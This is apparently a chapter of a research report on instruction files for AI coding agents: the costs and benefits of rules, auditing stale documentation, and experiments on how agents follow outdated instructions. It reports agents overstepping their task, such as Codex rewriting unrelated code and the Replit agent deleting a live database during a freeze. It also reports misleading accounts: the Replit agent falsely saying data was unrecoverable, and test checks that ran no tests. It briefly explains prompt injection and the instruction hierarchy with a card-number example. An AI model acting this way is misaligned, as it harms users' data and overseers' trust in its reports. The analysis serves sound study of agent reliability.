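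Adding a comment is much easier than most of what teams ask of agents. McMillan's results suggest that an agent can find one simple rule in a long file, but they don't show that it can follow many demanding rules at once. If an agent follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in 67% of tasks where 20 rules apply and in 36% of tasks where 50 do.

The available evidence on demanding rules supports the same conclusion. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an experiment in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as researchers added requirements for how to structure the code. But some of that drop may have occurred because the requirements made the task harder, which would affect human programmers too. OpenAI's engineers also tried a single large instruction file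 for one of their projects, then stopped using the file.

Adding a rules file can also lower an agent's test scores. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that four coding agents passed 98.2% of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9% with one. Nearly all of the loss came from Codex, whose score fell by a third. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Whether a rules file lowers scores may therefore depend on the agent.

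The software that runs an agent, which contains its standing prompts and tools, can also grow more complex. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Tokens per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 to 668,000, with no significant improvement in success. However, releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, so some additions may have helped while others canceled the benefit. The study tested software, not instruction files, but a team that keeps adding rules without testing them could also increase token use without improving success.

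### Where more procedure seems to have helped

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money in the first phase, partly because it sold things too cheaply. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent had to follow set procedures, such as researching a product's price and delivery time before making a customer an offer. The business did better, and Anthropic called the procedures one of the most effective changes.

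The shop is a useful example because it is outside software development. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the procedures, because Anthropic also gave the agent newer models and better tools and had no second shop for comparison. The procedures resemble the instructions that worked best in the coding experiments, since they required specific checks that the agent had been skipping.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer broader evidence in favor of written instructions. They examined open-source projects whose developers had started using coding agents, as well as the company repositories described above. In projects where agents were the first AI coding tool, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% if the developers had saved no files with instructions or other settings for AI tools, and by 27% if they had. Warnings from automated code checkers increased 1.7 times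 as much in the projects without such files.

Developers who write instructions for agents probably also review code more carefully, and they may use better models. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and present the results as a hypothesis for others to test. The hypothesis is plausible because code can become harder to maintain while still passing its tests, and Gloaguen and colleagues would not have detected an improvement in maintainability.

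### A worked decision

The payment team's choice about its refund code shows how to weigh these benefits and drawbacks. The team is replacing the old code, but most files still use it, so the agent copies the old pattern. One developer proposes adding a line to the instruction file that tells agents to use the new code. The figures below are invented, except where a study is named.

The agent does 400 tasks a month, of which 20 involve refunds. It uses the old code in 90% of those 20 tasks, and the team expects this to fall to 10% with the rule. Each mistake takes a reviewer 15 minutes to notice and correct. The monthly benefit is:

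20 × (0.90 − 0.10) × 15 = 240 minutes

The team then subtracts the costs:

- **Staleness:** With a review every six months, the rule is out of date about 6% of the time, as in the earlier model. If a stale rule costs as much as a correct one saves, the benefit falls by 12%, or 29 minutes.
- **Side effects:** The agent misapplies the rule in one out of 500 unrelated tasks, and each such mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. That comes to 23 minutes a month.
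- **Writing and approval:** One hour, spread over a year, is 5 minutes a month.
- **Upkeep:** Ten minutes every six months is about 2 minutes a month.
- **Tokens:** The line has 60 tokens, and the agent's software sends it to the model 50 times per task. At $3 per million tokens, this costs $3.60 a month, or about 4 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

The table compares this rule with one that would prevent the same kind of mistake in only one task a month. The team could put the second rule in the instruction file or in a skill. In a skill, it would not affect unrelated tasks, but the agent would get only half the benefit, in line with Wang and colleagues' result.

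| Minutes per month | Frequent rule in the instruction file | Rare rule in the instruction file | Rare rule in a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes avoided | 240 | 12 | 6 |
| Staleness | −29 | −1 | −1 |
| Side effects | −23 | −24 | 0 |
| Writing and approval | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Upkeep | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Tokens | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Net benefit | 177 | −24 | −4 |

The team should add the frequent rule and leave out the rare one. If a mistake took more than about 50 minutes to fix, even the rare rule would be worth adding. If a mistake could lose customers' money, the team would need an automatic check, because an agent can overlook a written rule.

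The cost of the line's own tokens hardly affects the result. Token costs would matter much more if the rule made the agent do extra work, such as running every test after each edit. If each of the 400 monthly tasks cost $1 and the rule raised that by 20%, it would add $80 a month, equivalent to 80 minutes of an engineer's time.

Side effects are the hardest drawback of a remedy to estimate, and they can include new failures. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's record of 118 agent failures, describes an automatic update that the developer added to stop agents from editing outdated copies of files. The update kept running while agents were working and caused further failures.

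The result depends most on how much the rule changes the agent's behavior. If the frequent rule raised the share of correct results by only 10 points, the average that Wang and colleagues found, it would save 30 minutes instead of 240. The team would then have a net loss of about 8 minutes a month. So the team should first test the rule by running the agent on past refund tasks with and without it.

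One run with an instruction file and one without aren't enough to show whether the file helps. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) compared an agent's work on one project with and without a 12-line instruction file. After a single run of the harder task with each version, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower. After five runs with each version, the median run was about 10% faster with the file. The foundation that maintains the AGENTS.md format published the article on its website and has an interest in a favorable result, but a single run can mislead whether or not the result favors the file.

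For the refund rule, running ten past tasks with each version would probably be enough, because a drop from nine mistakes to one is easy to see. But reliably detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement would take about 400 runs of each version. If the first 20 runs show no clear difference, the team can leave the rule out.

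## Finding out-of-date and contradictory instructions

A program can find many out-of-date instructions by comparing them with the system they describe, but a person has to confirm the results. In a study of 3,346 software projects, fewer than half of the apparent errors were real. Some instructions differ from the system because they state how the team wants it to work, and rewriting them to match the current system would defeat their purpose.

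### How an audit works

An audit starts by extracting statements that someone can check. In instruction files, these are mostly file and folder paths, commands, names used in the code, and dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may use which others. Ghimire and Damian extracted paths with a program that looks for folder diagrams and for code-formatted text containing a slash. Dependency rules took more work because developers write them as ordinary sentences. A keyword search found 1,645 candidates, and an AI model judged 357 of them to be dependency rules. Only 176 of these were precise enough for a program to check, and they contained 184 separate rules.

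The next step is to test each statement against the current system. The program checks a path by looking for the file, a name by searching the code, and a dependency rule by reading the import statements, the lines where one part of the code calls on another. A script can exist and still fail, so commands should be run in a safe copy of the system. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that maintainers with little time start with the commands that check every fix, since most tasks use them.

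The project's history then shows whether a failed statement was ever true. If a folder existed when a developer wrote the line but disappeared later, the line is stale. If the folder never existed, the developer may have mistyped its name or described a plan that nobody carried out. The search should cover the file's whole history. In its basic form, the checker in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* compares the current code only with the code at the document's last edit, so it would miss pyflow's outdated reference to its test folder, which had already moved by the time of that edit.

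Finally, a person reviews the flags. Ghimire and Damian examined 180 paths that appeared in instruction files but that their program couldn't find, and only 76 (42%) were real errors. Many of the others weren't paths in the project, were examples, or were files that the software generates when it runs.

The reviewer can also use the history to decide where to begin. Thirty of the 32 sampled paths that had existed and then disappeared were real errors, compared with 31% of those that had never existed. Suppose the payment team and its neighbors have 120 documents with 12 paths each, the study's rates apply, and each flag takes five minutes to review.

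| History of the missing path | Flags | Expected real errors | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existed, then disappeared | 15 | 14 | 1.3 hours |
| Never existed | 61 | 19 | 5.1 hours |

A reviewer with an hour or so to spare should therefore start with the paths that disappeared.

### How many errors audits find

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) tested whether a checker built for README files would also work on AI instruction files. The checker extracts names that look like code, keeps those that appeared in the code when developers first saved the file, and flags any that have since vanished from the code. Of 18,048 names, 230 (1.3%) had vanished, and these affected 82 of the 356 projects (23.0%). One file still mentioned a function, runDAGs, that the developers had apparently renamed.

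One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flags and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. The false flags were usually for common words that had once appeared in the code. The checker also misses errors because it doesn't check any names that developers added after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes therefore treat 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate. In 2022, the checker's developers found outdated references in the READMEs or wikis of 28.9% of GitHub's most popular projects. Instruction files may therefore be no worse than documents written for people.

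Ghimire and Damian's comparison of instruction files with READMEs supports the same conclusion. They checked 41,090 paths in instruction files and couldn't find about 5% of them. After adjusting for false alarms, they estimate that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. They consider the rates similar because the gap is small and the README estimate is less certain.

About 56% of the real errors in instruction files were wrong from the start, and the other 44% had become stale. Checking each instruction when someone saves it would therefore catch more than half of these errors, without needing any history.

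During the study, 1,151 paths became stale, and developers or their agents fixed 706 of them (61%). Most fixes were part of the same commit that moved or deleted the file. The unfixed paths had been out of date for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The best time to prompt a correction is therefore while someone is changing the code. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) describes a version of the README checker that scans every pull request and comments if the change would leave an outdated reference behind. Developers can then fix the reference or add it to a list of exceptions.

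By the end of the study, 6.8% of projects had at least one stale path that nobody had fixed. The researchers followed files for a median of 67 days, so this is roughly 3% of projects a month, a little above the 2% of documents in the capacity model. The rate may fall as files get older. Half of the stale paths whose removal date was known had gone stale within 20 days of being written, perhaps because the developers were still reorganizing the code. But the study was too short to find many paths that took a year to go stale.

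### Reconciling 2.2% with 23.0%

An error rate of 2.2% and a finding that 23.0% of projects have errors sound incompatible, but one counts statements and the other counts projects. Ghimire and Damian's projects had an average of about 12 paths each. If every path has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of projects with at least one error is:

1 − 0.978^12 ≈ 0.23

About 98% of the paths in instruction files can therefore be accurate while nearly a quarter of projects contain an error. The calculated result matches Treude and Baltes' figure almost exactly, but this is partly a coincidence because the calculation relies on assumptions that don't hold.

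Errors are not independent, because when a team renames a folder, every line that mentions it becomes wrong at once. Errors therefore cluster in some projects and leave others untouched. The number of paths also varies, with a median of only 9. With the raw rate of 5.3% missing paths, the same formula predicts that 52% of projects would have none missing, but the actual figure was 72%. The formula probably also overstates the share of projects with a real error.

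The two studies also looked for different things. Treude and Baltes checked paths, functions, libraries and other names, about 51 per project, but counted only those that had become stale. Ghimire and Damian's 2.2% covers only paths and includes those that were never right. Their closest equivalent to the 23.0% is the 6.8% of projects with an unfixed stale path.

Finally, the 23.0% includes flags that nobody confirmed. If 36% of the flagged projects had only false or unclear flags, as in the inspected sample, the figure would fall to about 15%. A team can reasonably expect a few percent of its paths and names to be wrong, but it can't infer from either study how many errors its own files contain, because most projects have none and a few have many.

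### Rules that the code already violates

Dependency rules were much less accurate than paths. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian tested, the code already violated 33 (18%) on the day developers wrote them. Nearly all of those 33 were still violated at the end of the study. The true share is probably higher, because when the researchers checked 40 rules that their program had passed, they found violations in 5.

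These rules had never described the code correctly, so they had not become out of date. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of the rules seem to describe the system that developers were working toward. One file told agents not to import MUI, a toolkit for building web pages, because "we are actively removing it". The code imported MUI in 132 places when the developers wrote the rule and in 74 by the end of the study. An audit would report a violation on both dates, even though the team was making progress. Another project banned a data-handling library from part of its code, but that part used the library in 107 places at both the start and the end.

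In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) found that existing code often violates other kinds of rules too. Sharma used AI to turn the instructions for 12 Python projects into automatic checks, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in their code. About 83% of a sample were genuine. However, an AI model had written these instructions from the projects' guidelines and settings, so the result is weak evidence about files that developers write themselves.

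When a statement doesn't match the code, the remedy depends on whether the statement describes how the system works now or how the team wants it to work. If a description is wrong, somebody should correct the text, but a mismatch with an intention may mean that the code still has to change. The wording doesn't always show which kind of statement it is. Xu and Wu give the example "Use print() for progress messages", which sounds like an order but may only record how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and it would still be one even if people committed code without running the tests.

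The payment team's refund rule describes the code the team wants, but most files still use the old code. A simple audit would therefore flag the rule on the first day, and an AI tool told to make the document match the code might then reverse it. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The team could write: "Use the new refund code. Files in the old billing folder still use the old code until we replace them, so don't copy them."

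### Contradictions and other configuration smells

Programmers use the word "smell" for a sign that something may be wrong. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, collected six smells from 14 articles of advice on instruction files, then looked for them in 100 popular projects. They detected two smells with simple counts and four with an AI model, and one researcher checked the model's flags.

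| Smell | How the researchers detected it | Files flagged | Files confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | 200 lines or more | 42 | — |
| Never revised | Only one commit | 24 | — |
| Repeats rules that automatic tools already enforce | AI model | 62 | 58 |
| Contains instructions that belong in a skill | AI model | 35 | 29 |
| Mentions another document without explaining its purpose | AI model | 16 | 14 |
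| Contains conflicting instructions | AI model | 28 | 16 |

Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one smell, but the researchers didn't test whether any smell made agents perform worse. They drew their list of smells from practitioners' advice. The 200-line limit, for instance, comes from Anthropic's documentation, but McMillan's experiment found that longer files had no detectable effect on whether agents followed a simple instruction.

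The smell for never-revised files is meant to catch files that a coding agent generated and developers then left alone. All 24 projects had made other changes since creating the file, and two had made more than 1,500. That makes neglect more likely, but an unchanged file can still be correct, so the test is mainly useful for choosing which files to review first.

Conflicting instructions are a clearer fault. One project's file had an instruction for agents to put new components in one folder, followed by steps for creating them in another. A path checker would miss this conflict if both folders existed. The AI model was also least reliable at finding conflicts, with only 57% of those it flagged confirmed. Judging from the published percentages, 13 of the 16 files with real conflicts had at least 200 lines.

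Longer files are more likely to contain contradictions, because any two instructions can conflict. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks, which make 1,540 possible pairs. Mason labeled each block by subject and by whether it required or prohibited something, then compared only the pairs that could plausibly conflict. Mason found four direct contradictions, in which one passage told the agent to "always" use a to-do list tool and another told it never to use the tool while saving changes. Mason also found 13 cases where several passages stated the same rule in slightly different words. These copies did not yet conflict, but they could if someone edited only one.

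Mason estimates that a program without AI could have detected 20 of the 21 problems found this way, although it would need the labels that Mason added by hand. The study covers the system prompts of three coding agents, but Mason compared pairs of blocks only in Claude Code's, so the study doesn't show how well this method works on other documents.

The number of document pairs to check for contradictions grows much faster than the number of documents. A team with 120 documents has 7,140 pairs to compare, and a team with 480 has 114,960, about 16 times as many. Sorting documents by subject first makes the comparison manageable, since a rule about refunds will rarely contradict one about office keys.

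### Faults that automated audits miss

A checker that looks only for missing names will overlook most documentation errors. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, ran the README checker on 6,000 commits from six large projects, including Linux, and it found none of the errors those commits had introduced. They also built an AI system that looks for documentation that conflicts with the code or with outside sources. It found 244 errors, 75% of its flags were correct, and it cost less than a cent per commit to run.

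| Fault | Errors found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program no longer behaves as described | 81 | The text says 30 steps, but the default is 9 |
| Something outside the project doesn't match | 63 | The address of an installation script no longer works |
| A feature is missing from the text | 48 | A list of data fields omits one |
| A command or setup step is wrong | 27 | A build command lacks a required option |
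| Two documents or names disagree | 24 | The Italian page requires an older version than the English page |

The remaining error was a typo. Of the 81 false alarms, 32 would also be useful in a full audit, because they concerned plausible errors older than the commit under review. If all 32 were real, about 85% of the flags would be worth a maintainer's time. Another 14 false alarms came from lists that their writers never meant to be complete, which a program can't easily tell from lists with missing items.

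These results depend heavily on the project. About 80% of the errors came from two projects whose maintainers had not yet replied to the researchers' reports. Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors reported to them, but in React, only 21% of the system's flags were correct. Baek and colleagues also didn't count all the errors in the documentation, so nobody knows how many the system missed, but two general-purpose AI tools found dozens that it hadn't. One of those tools was particularly good at finding commands that failed when it ran them.

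Even running a command may not reveal that it is out of date. The payment team's old undo command still runs, so an auditor would have to release a faulty version of the payment service in a test environment, run the command and see whether the service recovers. Some rules can't be tested this way. Of the 788 checks that Sharma generated, 93 needed an AI model's judgment each time because the rules depended on what the code was for.

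### Auditing policies written for people

The same steps should work for a company's policies, although these studies tested them only on software projects. The payment team's policy names the people who must approve database changes, so an auditor can compare those names with the staff directory. The auditor can also compare spending limits with the payment system's settings, and legal references with current law. If the directory records when people left, the auditor can also tell whether an approver's name was wrong from the start or became outdated.

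The error rates are less likely to carry over. People notice a missing folder as soon as they try to open it, but an outdated approval rule can go unnoticed for years. A company also has no single equivalent of the code to show how work is really done, so auditors would need to compare procedures with system logs, interview staff or watch people work.

If practice differs from policy, the auditor still has to find out which one should change. Suppose a policy requires two people to approve refunds above $1,000, but the logs show that 30 of the last 200 such refunds had only one approver. If the finance director raised the limit to $5,000 and nobody updated the policy, the policy is out of date. If nobody approved a change, staff are ignoring a safeguard against fraud, and editing the policy to match what they do would remove that safeguard. An AI tool can find the 30 refunds, but the person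 responsible for the policy has to decide whether the rule still applies.

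## Predicting what agents do when their instructions are out of date

Coding agents usually follow an out-of-date instruction when their task leads them to it, even if the existing code shows that it is wrong. The damage depends on whether the old way still works. In experiments, agents that followed an outdated coding convention wrote code that didn't match the rest of the project. Agents that tried an outdated folder or test command found that it no longer worked, but they got around the problem and nearly always fixed the bug.

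### Why an instruction file can outrank the code

Xu and Wu trace this behavior to how each kind of text reaches the model. Claude Code delivers the instruction file in a user message, after a preamble stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output, the text that a program returns to the agent.

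AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output because of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or file that an agent is likely to read. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, in which system messages come first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's, then tool output. Working down the ranking, the model should follow each instruction that is compatible with those it is already following and ignore the rest.

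Suppose a bank's developers forbid an agent to reveal card numbers, and a user asks for a list of yesterday's refunds. The agent can provide the list without breaking the ban. If a file it opens contains an order to add the card numbers, the agent can't obey both the order and the ban, so it should leave the numbers out.

This procedure gives existing code almost no weight. A rule to report messages with `print` excludes any response that uses `logging`, however many existing modules use `logging`, because those modules are only examples and don't exclude any response.

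OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists tool output under "No Authority" unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update without mentioning any change to the ranking.

Despite this ranking, the same version of the Model Spec allows a model to set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken. It also recommends asking the user before any potentially costly action if the user may have made an error. An agent that stops to ask about a stale rule is therefore behaving as OpenAI intends, but it can't get an answer if nobody is watching.

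In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that agents rank instructions by where they appear. In 916 runs with nine older models, they placed contradictory rules in different parts of the text an agent receives. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, ahead of rules in tool and skill descriptions. Agents may therefore follow a stale rule in a project file over a correct one in a skill description. However, only six of the nine models showed exactly this order, and the finding about tool descriptions may not apply to tool output.

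### Conventions that the code no longer follows

To test how agents handle stale conventions, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each, the instruction file gave one set of conventions and all the existing code followed another. They asked agents to add a feature to each project, which required four or five choices between the two sets. In each pair of conventions, such as print and logging, each option was the stale one in some projects, so a model's general preference for one couldn't explain the results. They ran Claude Code and Codex on each project twice with an extra sentence about which source to trust and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

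Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. But Claude Code followed the file less than half the time when choosing how to store money and settings.

The two agents behaved very differently in other respects. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing files that still used the other conventions and concluded that the code was at fault, describing the files as going "against CLAUDE.md". A reviewer who trusts such a reply may ask somebody to change code that was already right.

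Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. In one case, Codex replaced a named list of columns with plain text values, so the tests could no longer find the list. The feature request had not mentioned conventions.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a wrong rule does compared with no rule. Their agents wrote a series of twelve small functions in a project where ten conventions were open to dispute, such as whether to store money in whole cents or as decimal fractions. The researchers classified one form of each convention as better and counted how often agents used it, over ten trials per condition and 3,385 decisions in all.

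| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better form |
|---|---|
| A written standard that required the better form, and code that followed it | 100% |
| Only code that followed the better form | 33% |
| A written standard that required the worse form, and code that followed the better one | 0% |

Agents copied good examples in the code only a third of the time, even when nothing contradicted them. When agents were also given a wrong standard, the examples didn't help at all. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than keeping it.

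That advice fits a file in which every rule is wrong, as in the experiment. Most real files contain only a few errors. If a share *w* of a file's rules is wrong and agents follow every rule, they make the better choice in 1 − *w* of cases, compared with 0.33 if the team deletes the file. Keeping the file is therefore better until about two-thirds of its rules are wrong. A team that finds one stale convention among 20 is better off removing or correcting that line and keeping the other 19. The calculation assumes that one bad rule doesn't affect how agents treat the others. In related trials, agents kept following the rules that matched the code when others in the same standard contradicted it.

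Those 39 related trials also complicate the explanation based on ranking. Agents followed the written standard on every disputed decision, but the standard was an ordinary file in the project, and the tasks apparently included an instruction to read it. If so, its text reached the model as tool output, as the code did. The ranking can still account for the result, because a user who tells an agent to read a standard delegates authority to it. But code only shows what somebody once did, so agents may also favor a written rule simply because it states outright what somebody wants. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

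Moving a stale rule out of the instruction file may not be enough. If the file still directs agents to a separate style guide, a stale rule in that guide may influence them just as much.

### The one-sentence fix and where it could backfire

The sentence that Xu and Wu tested applies when documentation and existing code disagree. It directs agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to list every inconsistency in their final reply. The researchers put it in the user's personal instruction file, which the agent loads in every project.

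| | Claude Code without it | Claude Code with it | Codex without it | Codex with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This fits the ranking explanation, because the sentence is an instruction and agents obey it by following the code. It doesn't prove that explanation, because agents that favor explicit statements would respond the same way.

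The remedy is attractive because nobody has to find the stale line first. But in all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right. In real projects, the code sometimes needs to change instead. Nearly a fifth of the dependency rules in the audit described above conflicted with the code on the day developers wrote them, often because the developers were trying to move away from old code.

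We can infer that the sentence would work against such rules, but no experiment has tested this. An agent that gives existing code precedence would copy the payment team's old refund code, which the team's rule was meant to prevent. The consequences could be worse with a security rule. If a team forbids agents to write card numbers to a log but three old files still do it, the sentence could lead an agent to treat the leak as the project's convention.

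Whether the sentence helps overall depends on how often the code is right. Let *q* be the share of conflicts in which it is, and suppose that agents respond to the sentence in the same way whichever side is right. The share of correct choices is then:

Without the sentence: 0.042*q* + 0.901(1 − *q*)

With the sentence: 0.914*q* + 0.086(1 − *q*) at most

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.48. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the sentence is worth adding only when the code is right in at least about half of the conflicts. That is probably true of a project whose instruction file mostly records how things are done, but probably not of one that is in the middle of replacing its old code.

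A team could reduce the risk by exempting rules it has marked as planned changes or safety requirements. It could also keep only the request to report inconsistencies, which favors neither side. Xu and Wu didn't test either version. The reporting request alone probably wouldn't stop Claude Code from following a stale file, since Claude Code already reported the conflicts and followed the file anyway. But it might let a reviewer see Codex's choices.

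Two developers on the same team can also get opposite results from the same project instructions if the sentence is in a personal file. Anthropic lets an organization install a central CLAUDE.md for everyone who uses a machine, which would give them all the same sentence. Claude may still follow a project rule that contradicts it, though.

### Commands and folders that no longer exist

An agent can discover that a folder name is wrong by using it, which is not true of a wrong convention. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three outdated lines from real instruction files. One gave pyflow's old test command (described earlier), one gave the wrong location for a file in a tool called cog, and one gave an outdated procedure for adding a component to a project called aghub. Each project's developers had edited the instruction file at least twice after the line became wrong without correcting it.

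The researchers planted small bugs in the code and asked agents to fix them. For each of 22 bugs, they compared three versions of the instruction file, in which the line was stale, corrected or removed. They ran Claude Code 732 times in total, using two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table counts the runs in which an agent tried to use the old location.

| Subject of the line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
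|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The task largely determined whether agents used the stale line. Every fix to pyflow ended with a test, so nearly every agent ran the outdated command. None of the cog bugs required the file whose location was wrong, so the agents never looked for it, although the stale line was in their context window throughout. This shows only that one stale file location didn't distract agents from unrelated work, not that stale locations are harmless in general.

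In the aghub project, the wording of the bug report also affected how often agents went to the outdated folder. They did so in 39 of 40 runs when the report mentioned only the general area of the problem. When it named the faulty function, Haiku did so in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report had given Sonnet the current location.

#### Failures that looked like successes

The old test command failed, but Claude Code didn't mark it as a failure. The agents had added a step to show only part of the output, a common way to save space in the context window, and the computer reported that step's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. This happened in none of its 40 runs with the corrected command.

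Agents that used an old location then found the current one in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two steps. Across all 732 runs, agents fixed the bug in 724, with no detectable difference between the three versions of the instructions. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, every Sonnet run produced exactly the same fix, whatever the instruction file contained. A team that judges agents only by their finished work would not notice the outdated line.

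The effect on effort was small and hard to measure. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a command) per task with the stale test command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. Neither this difference nor Sonnet's increase in tokens was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Haiku made 16.0 calls with the stale command and 18.2 with the corrected one, but its runs varied too much to draw a conclusion from the difference. In the other two projects, the researchers detected no overall difference in effort for either model.

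Removing the test command didn't save Sonnet any work. It again averaged 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers had deleted the line. If a task needs the information, correcting a stale line is therefore better than deleting it.

No agent edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none suggested correcting the stale line. They had been asked to fix a bug and may have kept to that task. In 22 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file, often adding that it had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug. Agents explicitly asked to repair documentation might act differently.

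The payment team's old undo command is more dangerous than pyflow's test command because it still runs, so the agent gets no error that could prompt it to look for the new one. The team should therefore add a step to the procedure in which the agent checks whether payments have recovered.

### The interest over 1,000 sessions

Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the extra work a stale line causes in a single session, but many sessions can use the same instruction file. If 1,000 sessions each needed pyflow's test command and Sonnet's average held, the stale line would add about 2,000 tool calls and 43 million tokens. At $3 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier, that is $129, or 13 cents a session. Correcting the line might take an engineer five minutes, which costs $5 at $60 an hour, so the correction would pay for itself after about 39 sessions.

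These figures are rough. Most of the extra tokens would be text that the model had already processed, which AI companies bill at a large discount. With a 90% discount, the correction would take about 390 sessions to pay off, or about 3,900 if only a tenth of the sessions ran those tests. The true difference could also be close to zero, since neither the extra calls nor the extra tokens passed a strict statistical test.

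The misleading checks may matter more than the tokens. At the rate in the experiment, the first check would run no tests in about 475 of the 1,000 sessions. Sonnet always went on to run real tests, but in 2 of its 40 runs, Haiku tried the old command and never ran real tests afterward. That rate would mean about 50 sessions in 1,000, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Unchecked fixes did little harm in the experiment because the bugs were easy, but more of them would be wrong in harder work.

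The debt need not last for 1,000 sessions. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in its final reply in 17 of 40 runs, so a maintainer who read every reply would probably learn about it within the first few sessions. Haiku mentioned it in only 3 of 40, so a maintainer might have to read a dozen or more replies. Both models were much more likely to work around the problem than to report it.

A stale convention can cost far more than a stale command. Suppose one applies to 100 of the 1,000 sessions, agents follow it in 90 of them, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to find and fix each mistake. That takes 22.5 hours, or $1,350 at the same hourly rate. These figures are invented apart from the 90%, but they show why reviewers' time usually adds more to the total cost than the agent's does. If reviewers miss the mistakes, there is no immediate cost, but the project ends up with two conventions,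 and later agents have bad examples to copy.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

The agents in the experiments worked alone, but outdated text can also cause harm when a person acts on it. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping website, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, mentioned earlier, an engineer followed an AI tool's advice that was based on an outdated wiki. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It attributed the wiki incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and said it had updated its internal guidance.

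The Financial Times gave AI a larger role in Amazon's outages. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper reported four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out. It had seen an early version of an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and a later version from which someone had deleted that reference before managers met to discuss the outages. Amazon disputes this coverage and says the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

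The outdated wiki appears only in Amazon's account, so the Financial Times' reporting doesn't confirm it independently. The reported pattern of AI-assisted changes isn't evidence about stale documents either, since such changes can fail for many other reasons.

If Amazon's account is right, the incident differs from the experiments because a wiki page that an AI tool looks up normally reaches the model as tool output, not as a high-ranking instruction. The page can still mislead the model if nothing contradicts it. Xu and Wu note that agents act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter. Their sentence about trusting existing code might not have helped, because the engineer may have needed operational knowledge that the code doesn't contain. If the page had shown when somebody last confirmed it, both the tool and the engineer would have had a reason for caution.

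### When an agent ignores a clear rule

An agent can also do serious damage when its instructions are short, clear and up to date. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose product builds and runs software from written requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false.

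Documentation sprawl doesn't explain this incident, because the rule was up to date and the agent didn't have to find it among hundreds of pages. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program could not reach its customers' data.

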